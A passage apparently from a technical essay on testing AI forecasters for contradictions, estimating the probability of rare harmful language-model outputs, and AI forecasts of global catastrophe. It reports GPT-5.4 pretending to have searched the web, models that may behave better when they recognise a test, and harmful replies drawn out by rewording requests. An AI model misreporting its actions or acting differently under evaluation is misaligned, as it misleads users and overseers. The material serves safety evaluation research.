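These correlations come from only 12 to 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with different instructions. With so few, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Only the two conditional checks had correlations above that on both sets of questions. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so all ten checks together did only slightly better than MMLU.

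### Tests on newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens.) They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked 14 separate questions about which range the next day's return would fall in. They then used all 14 answers together to calculate the largest guaranteed profit a trader could make per dollar staked.

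In one case, a model gave a 40.00% probability to one range, 38.33% to the next and 81.67% to the two combined. A trader who buys the two ranges and sells the combination makes 3.34 cents on three one-dollar bets, or 1.1 cents per dollar.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Profits differed significantly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores differed significantly in only 32. Checking for contradictions can therefore distinguish models with far less data than scoring their forecasts against outcomes. But some models' training data may have included the outcomes, and the study covers only one kind of question.

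The results for GPT-OSS-120B also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the contradictions, although the model had no more information about the stock. Evaluators learn more by asking related questions separately, because a system that sees them together can make its answers agree.

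Models with access to news also make contradictory forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search engine and questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions written by another model. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have summed to 100%, but the sums were off by a root mean square of 22 percentage points.

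None of these measurements requires waiting for outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a stock's return on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 checks on questions that won't resolve until 2028.

### Contradictions between 0.1% and 1%

At extreme probabilities, these measures miss differences that could matter a great deal. The table applies Paleka and colleagues' formula to pairs of forecasts for the same event.

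| Forecasts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.010 |
| 50% and 91% | 41 | 10 | 0.241 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 0.0047 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.09 | 10 | 0.0005 |

A forecaster can give the same disaster a 0.1% chance in one answer and a 1% chance in another and still pass, because the profit is less than 0.01. The forecaster would fail only if the second answer were over 1.7%. Paleka and colleagues' other measure treats each forecast as if it came from 400 simulations of the future. The pair passes that check too, because the disaster would occur in at most about four of the 400 simulations.

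An evaluator who cares about disasters could compare odds instead. If a system gives the same event probabilities of 0.1% and 1%, at least one forecast is wrong by a factor of about three or more. But rounding then matters, because a system that rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point reports 0.1% for any probability from 0.05% to 0.15%.

The wording of the questions also matters more, because a small difference in a deadline or definition can change a tiny probability severalfold without the forecaster contradicting itself. Yuan and colleagues inspected 50 sets of related questions of each type and found no mistakes, but up to 5.8% of sets could still contain them. If real contradictions are rarer than that, most of the apparent ones could come from badly matched questions.

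Another way to expose errors in small probabilities is to add them up. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 chemical plants a 0.1% chance of a serious accident next year, but gives a 20% chance that at least one plant has an accident. The chance of at least one accident can't be higher than the sum of the plants' chances, which is 5%, whether or not the accidents are independent. If the forecaster traded at these odds, someone could buy a ticket for each plant that pays $1 if it has an accident, for 5 cents in total, sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if any plant does, for 20 cents, and be sure of making at least 15 cents. If the 20% is right, the plants' average risk is at least 0.4%, four times what the forecaster stated.

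Evaluators should look at this total profit rather than the profit per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would divide the 15 cents among 51 bets, giving only 0.3 cents per bet.

### Consistent but wrong

Now suppose accidents are independent. The forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% for each plant, and the chance of at least one accident at 4.9%. These forecasts are consistent with each other. But if each plant's true risk is 1%, the chance of at least one accident is 39%, so the forecaster has understated every risk and still passes every consistency check.

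A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses as the basis for such tests, explains why this is possible. A trader has no guaranteed profit if and only if the forecasts fit some probability distribution, which doesn't have to be the right one. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. According to Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything also passes at least the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks.

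If a system passes 3,000 independent checks, the rule of three limits its rate of contradictions to about 0.1% on questions like those. That limit doesn't cover errors that the answers share. Wang's worst-case proof rules out a guarantee without labels for the same reason. *Probability Contracts* (2026) measures shared errors with questions whose exact probabilities are known, but those probabilities aren't known for a superhuman forecaster's most important questions.

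### Removing contradictions without adding knowledge

Developers might respond to failed checks by training or adjusting a system until it passes. One mathematical reason to expect this to help a little is that, for any contradictory set of forecasts, some consistent set has a better total Brier score however the events turn out.

Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. Replacing both forecasts with 45% improves their total Brier score for every possible election result. This guarantee applies only to the total, so a forecast that someone relies on may still get worse. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, for example, the change moves the first forecast from the correct 40% to 45%.

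When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set, its Brier score on the original questions improved by only 2.8%. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself, the contradictions disappeared but the score got 4% worse.

They had more success training a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all the related answers. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. But a version trained without a penalty for contradictions improved the score by about as much, 9.7%, while keeping many more of the contradictions. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the extra reasoning, not from the penalty.

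*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training a model against a simulated trader removed its contradictions and made it more accurate about facts than a comparison model. But the training also rewarded the model for matching known answers, so the result doesn't show that removing contradictions would be enough to improve accuracy where no answers are known.

Training for accuracy can also reduce contradictions, though unevenly. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model to forecast better and then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks. The trader's profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but the model got worse on the negation check.

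A developer who trains against only some of the checks can also make a forecaster look better while it gets worse. Paleka and colleagues repeatedly adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 100%. On the news questions, the trader's average profit on the negation check fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but its profit on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131 and the forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Similar adjustments for paraphrases and expected evidence slightly improved the Brier score. An evaluator who ran only the negation check would have seen a large improvement even though the forecasts had become less accurate. Keeping the conditional check secret from the developer and running it as well would have given the evaluator a warning.

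## Estimating how often a language model will do something rare

Consistency checks can't catch errors that all of a system's answers share, and for most forecasts nobody can find out the true probability. One exception is the probability that a language model will produce a certain output. Experimenters can run a small model billions of times, count the rare outputs, and use the counts to test methods that estimate the same probability from far fewer runs.

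Rare outputs matter because so many people use these models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 2,500 times a day.

### Ground truth by brute force

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low probability estimation. The aim is to estimate

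P(C(M(x)) = 1)

where x is an input drawn at random from a specified distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output has the property in question and 0 if not.

The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each input, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. The rare event was that a particular token had the highest score.

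To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Direct sampling is nearly useless with so few runs, because even if a token never appears, the rule of three excludes only probabilities above about 1 in 22,000.

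Even brute-force sampling gives only rough probabilities for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its measured probability is about 48% of the probability itself.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that triggers the rare output far more often, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and g(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each input that triggers the output counts as p(x)/g(x) instead of 1:

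estimate = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the inputs that trigger the output

Suppose a model receives six random digits and misbehaves only on 777777, a one-in-a-million input. An experimenter instead makes each digit a 7 90% of the time. The string 777777 then comes up in 53% of draws, and each occurrence counts as 0.000001/0.53 instead of 1. The estimate is still one in a million on average, and with 100 draws its standard error is 9% of that value. Direct sampling would need about 113 million draws to be as precise.

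Suppose the model also misbehaves on 123456, so the true probability is two in a million. The new distribution produces 123456 about once in 530 billion draws, so the experimenter will almost certainly still report about one in a million. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates average out to the truth over endless repetitions, but in practice it measures only the triggers that the new distribution is likely to produce.

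Wu and Hilton built their new distributions from gradients, which show how much a small change to each part of an input would raise the target token's score. One method makes tokens that should raise the score more likely at each position separately, recalculates the gradients on the new inputs, and repeats. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that favours high-scoring inputs. The random walk can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. It did better than the position-by-position method on larger models and worse on smaller ones.

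### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible. Estimating that hash's probability is still easy, because hashes behave like random numbers.

Activation extrapolation also estimates the probability of a rare output without finding any examples of it. Experimenters run the model on ordinary inputs and record its activations, the numbers it calculates internally. They then fit a distribution to these activations and calculate how much of its probability falls on values that would produce the rare output.

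The simplest version uses the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Suppose the target scores 10 points below the best of the other tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the target scores highest on about one in 3.5 million inputs. But if the standard deviation is really 2.1, the probability is more than three times as high. In Wu and Hilton's tests, a similar method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

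Wu and Hilton's more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts. One lies along the direction that leads most directly to the target token, and the other is the rest. QLD then pairs each input's first part with every input's second part, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. QLD treats the two parts as independent, but the procedure ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If they are not independent, the estimated probability of a rare combination can be badly wrong, as it can when separately written versions of flight software are assumed to fail independently.

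Both importance sampling methods beat QLD in these tests. Wu and Hilton still want better ways to extrapolate, partly because developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to training on the triggers someone has found, which developers already do.

Researchers at the same organization, the Alignment Research Center, have since tried to avoid sampling altogether. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. The method's advantage over direct sampling grew as events became rarer, but they tested it on networks that had random weights and were much simpler than language models.

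### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into several fairly likely steps. It needs a score that rises as the event gets closer, and a series of increasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the event itself. With nine levels,

P(score ≥ L₉) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L₉ given score ≥ L₈)

If each of the nine factors is one in ten, the event has a probability of one in a billion. A typical procedure goes like this:

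1. Draw 1,000 samples and set the first level so that the top 100 pass.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Make random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level.
4. Set the next level and repeat until the samples reach the event, then multiply the fractions that passed.

If the samples at every stage were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion samples to match that. The real error is larger, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. Splitting also has trouble with failures that come without warning, because inputs that score no higher than harmless ones until the last step will probably drop out early.

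According to *SCARCE* (2026), engineers have long used a version of this method to estimate how often structures fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to prompts, using increasingly severe responses as the levels.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations instead of text. Changing one word can alter a model's output completely, but a small change to an activation usually has a small effect, so the samples can move gradually towards the rare output. But the samples may reach activations that no text would produce.

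### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

The best method depends on how experimenters score errors. Squared error doesn't work for probabilities this small, because it can favor an estimate of zero. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has 1/81 the squared error of an estimate of one in 100,000.

Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

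q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

This is a proper score, and it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. But it is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when it finds no triggers. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those true probabilities in real use.

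Their alternative, the shifted-power Bregman loss, is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. When α is above 1.5, the underestimate gets the larger penalty. The table shows the penalties when the true probability is one in a million, using the values of ε from Parulekar and Liu's main comparison.

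| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | New loss, α = 1.5 | New loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (ten times too high) | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10 million (ten times too low) | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | 1,065 | 3.0 million |

The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but depends heavily on ε. When α is 2, dividing ε by ten multiplies the penalty by ten. Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of the methods did not change when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

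The choice of α affected the ranking. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark with α at 1.5, the splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD did better than the splitting method, because it tends to overestimate and the loss at that setting penalizes overestimates lightly.

QLD's overestimates are largest for the rarest events, so they don't give someone worried about disasters a consistent safety margin. It would be more transparent to multiply the splitting method's estimates by a fixed factor, but that factor would have to be large because the method's errors vary more from token to token than QLD's do.

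### From single tokens to whole replies

Harmful behaviour usually takes more than one token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a request draws a harmful reply when the model samples each token according to its probability. The method samples replies from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weights each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered version. On five models, estimates from 1,000 of these samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

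Repeated sampling also made the models look much less safe. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 replies were randomly sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

The comparison with brute force covers only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 ordinary attempts, and some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for them to check. They also used a language model to judge the replies, and even rare mistakes in its judgments could distort estimates this small.

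Liu and colleagues avoid using an altered model by applying a form of splitting to half-written replies. Suppose a model has started 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look worrying. The method replaces these 1,000 with 500 copies drawn from the worrying ten and 500 from the other 990. The worrying copies share a total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. If five of them end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, so misjudging which ones look worrying only makes it less precise.

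Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out a general framework with three stages: define the rare event, estimate its probability and study examples of it. They demonstrate it on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. Their rare event is a story that is very hard to read, according to a formula based on the length of words and sentences. They sample from distributions tilted towards such stories:

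p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(−λφ(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the model writes story x, φ(x) is the story's reading difficulty, and λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. The sampler cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that produces the tilted distribution. Samples from several tilts are then combined and reweighted.

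This method measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with about the same amount of generated text. However, the estimates of the lowest densities were still unstable. Some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the random walks, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

Studying the examples showed that many of the hardest stories contained endless repetition rather than difficult words. One was about a character called "Trurururu". The model gave such text a high probability even though the training data contained nothing like it, so an evaluator who looked only for sophisticated vocabulary would have missed these stories.

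### Predicting the worst of many queries

Before release, developers also need to account for queries they haven't tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. The team, mostly at Anthropic, measured this probability for a small set of queries and used the results to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

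The method borrows from extreme value theory. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

for some constants c and k. This makes −ln(−ln Q(n)) a straight line when plotted against ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries are ten times as rare. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

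Jones and colleagues tested this on requests to Claude models for dangerous information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries was too low 72% of the time.

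The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

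Most of these tests used one fixed piece of text as the behaviour, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test that counted a wider range of harmful replies had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But it used 100 to 500 replies per query, so it could measure only fairly high probabilities.

Risk can also add up when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 queries. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal baseline.

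The straight-line forecast did worse in a later test on real user prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

They show that chance variation in the test set tends to make this forecast too high, while a tail that curves away from the line can make it too high or too low. The most worrying error comes from a kind of query that the test set lacks. If one query in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, but 90,000 queries will contain about nine. The line is then fitted only to the other queries, and nothing in the test set reveals the problem.

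Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 without making the models less safe. But developers would need examples of each dangerous kind of query in the training data, so a kind that nobody had thought of could still surprise them.

### A developer's predictions after release

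The best comparison of predicted with observed rates is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model rewrite the old model's last reply without seeing it. A third model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeated the check on real conversations with the new model. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real data, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

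Across 60 predictions for three models, the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Among those that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests.

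The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

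Models rarely take the method's simulated conversations for tests. This is a strength because the estimated failure rate would be too low if a model behaved better when it recognized a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones, and its rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

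The method can't measure very rare failures. A failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky conversations and correcting for their overrepresentation afterwards, which would be a form of importance sampling. OpenAI hasn't yet shown that this would predict such rare failures in practice.

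### When the inputs change

The most demanding tests, with probabilities down to one in a billion, used models with at most four layers and inputs made of unrelated tokens. Checking such a small probability by brute force on a large model would take billions of replies and a judge that almost never makes mistakes. Developers would therefore have to trust the methods on large models without checking them at the probabilities that matter most.

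Each estimate also applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. They also used results for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups, which made the test much easier than predicting results for new requests.

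Jones and colleagues did not study how users change their behaviour in response to the model. Suppose a trigger that makes the model fail occurs in one ordinary query in a billion, and the model receives a billion queries a day. The estimate of one failure a day is correct until somebody posts the trigger online and 10,000 people try it. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment as new queries come in. That would help with gradual changes, but probably not with a trigger that spreads in a few hours.

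## AI forecasts of global catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, began publishing language models' forecasts of events that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Outcomes can't yet confirm these forecasts, and researchers can't check them by repeated trials, as they can when they run a small language model billions of times to check a tiny probability. Researchers instead judge the forecasters by their accuracy on earlier questions, by how well they predict each other's forecasts, and by nearer-term events that might give warning of a catastrophe.

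### What AIRO forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the project, called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with only one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO runs every week. Each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO then reports the median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

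At launch, AIRO forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within a year. The table compares its longer-range forecasts with those of the institute's panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, and those of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
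| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two models must both have given at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier.

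AIRO's forecasts also imply that the risk will rise sharply. If the chance is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, the remaining 0.46% covers a little over three years, or about 0.14% a year, which is 14 times the first year's risk. Both forecasts could be right, because AI may become much more dangerous, but a safe first year would then reveal little about the years after it.

The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because AI has caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which it says gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It adds that models can answer far more questions than people can without getting tired, and can update their answers as the news changes. But it describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people. ForecastBench also doesn't show whether events given a 0.01% chance happen 0.01% of the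 time.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same expert panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports a chance of more than 10% by 2030 for each of 18 kinds of AI catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates are all consistent with a 2% chance of an event that kills 800 million people.

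### How little the outcomes will show

By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without an AI-caused catastrophe to support a claim that the risk is at most 0.01% a year. Even ruling out a risk of 1% a year would take 299 years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. Aircraft engineers can shorten their wait by testing several copies of a system at once, but that isn't possible here because there is only one world to observe.

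The forecasts for 2030 can be checked sooner, but the outcomes will probably be weak evidence of their accuracy. Suppose one forecaster agrees with AIRO's 0.47% and another says 10%. If there is no catastrophe by then, the odds in favour of the first forecaster rise by only about 11%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the lower number, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

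### Accuracy on earlier questions

The 2022 tournament partly tested whether a forecaster who has been right about AI so far might also be right about its dangers. The organizers asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, including many that would resolve within a few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though the organizers had offered incentives for good arguments.

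The first results came in 2025, when 38 of the questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI achieved:

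| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

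Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction risk is over what advanced AI would do once it exists, which benchmark scores don't measure. After the tournament, the organizers asked how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that this condition raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' median from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the condition and still six times as high after it.

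The tournament found no relationship between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts no change will look good on such questions until something changes, and a catastrophe would be an extreme example of such a change.

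If all the forecasters share a false belief that doesn't affect their short-term forecasts, a track record can't reveal it. They might all believe, for example, that people would notice a dangerous AI system in time to stop it. That belief would have almost no effect on their forecasts of benchmark scores, but it could change the probability they give to catastrophe tenfold.

### Predicting another group's forecast

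Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question if nobody will score the answer in their lifetimes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward them sooner. The organizer recruits people with strong track records, divides them into separate groups and pays each person for how closely they predict another group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to look for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to look for the truth too.

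In a simplified version of their model, a forecaster cares partly about being right, with weight α, and partly about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. The best forecast is then

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' forecasts) / (α + π)

Under the model's assumption that everyone's information is correct on average, a forecaster's best guess at the others' average is her own estimate. She therefore reports that estimate whatever the two weights are.

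Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public in June 2021. The participants gave five percentiles for each of ten questions, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. A randomly chosen third competed for prizes for accuracy, measured by a Brier score. Another third competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the rest knew that a lottery would decide their prizes. In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors.

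| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the lottery (p = 0.001). Across all five percentiles, it did slightly worse than the Brier score (p = 0.03).

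This is good evidence that people try about as hard under reciprocal scoring as when they are scored on outcomes. But the superforecasters whose forecasts participants had to match were competing to be right about events a few weeks away. In a tournament about the year 2100, each group predicts the forecasts of another group that also has no outcomes to check against. The experiment also didn't elicit any percentiles more extreme than the 5th and 95th.

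Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect the other team to have. They may also leave out something they know, such as an article in a language few people read, because they think the other team doesn't know it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Forecasters may also settle on a lazy answer, or agree on one with a friend on the other team. The organizers can discourage this by keeping the teams anonymous and recruiting people known to work hard.

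None of these remedies helps if everyone honestly makes the same mistake. Suppose the true risk is 1%, but both groups have read the same misleading research and believe it is 0.1%. Each will correctly predict that the other says 0.1%, and everyone will get an excellent score.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters with high reciprocal scores gave lower risks. AI experts as a whole put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the top-scoring fifth of them, only five people, put it at 3%. This would be a reason to lower the estimate if reciprocal scores measured insight into the long term, but Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have scored well because they knew what their colleagues thought. They outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

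### Why AI models agree

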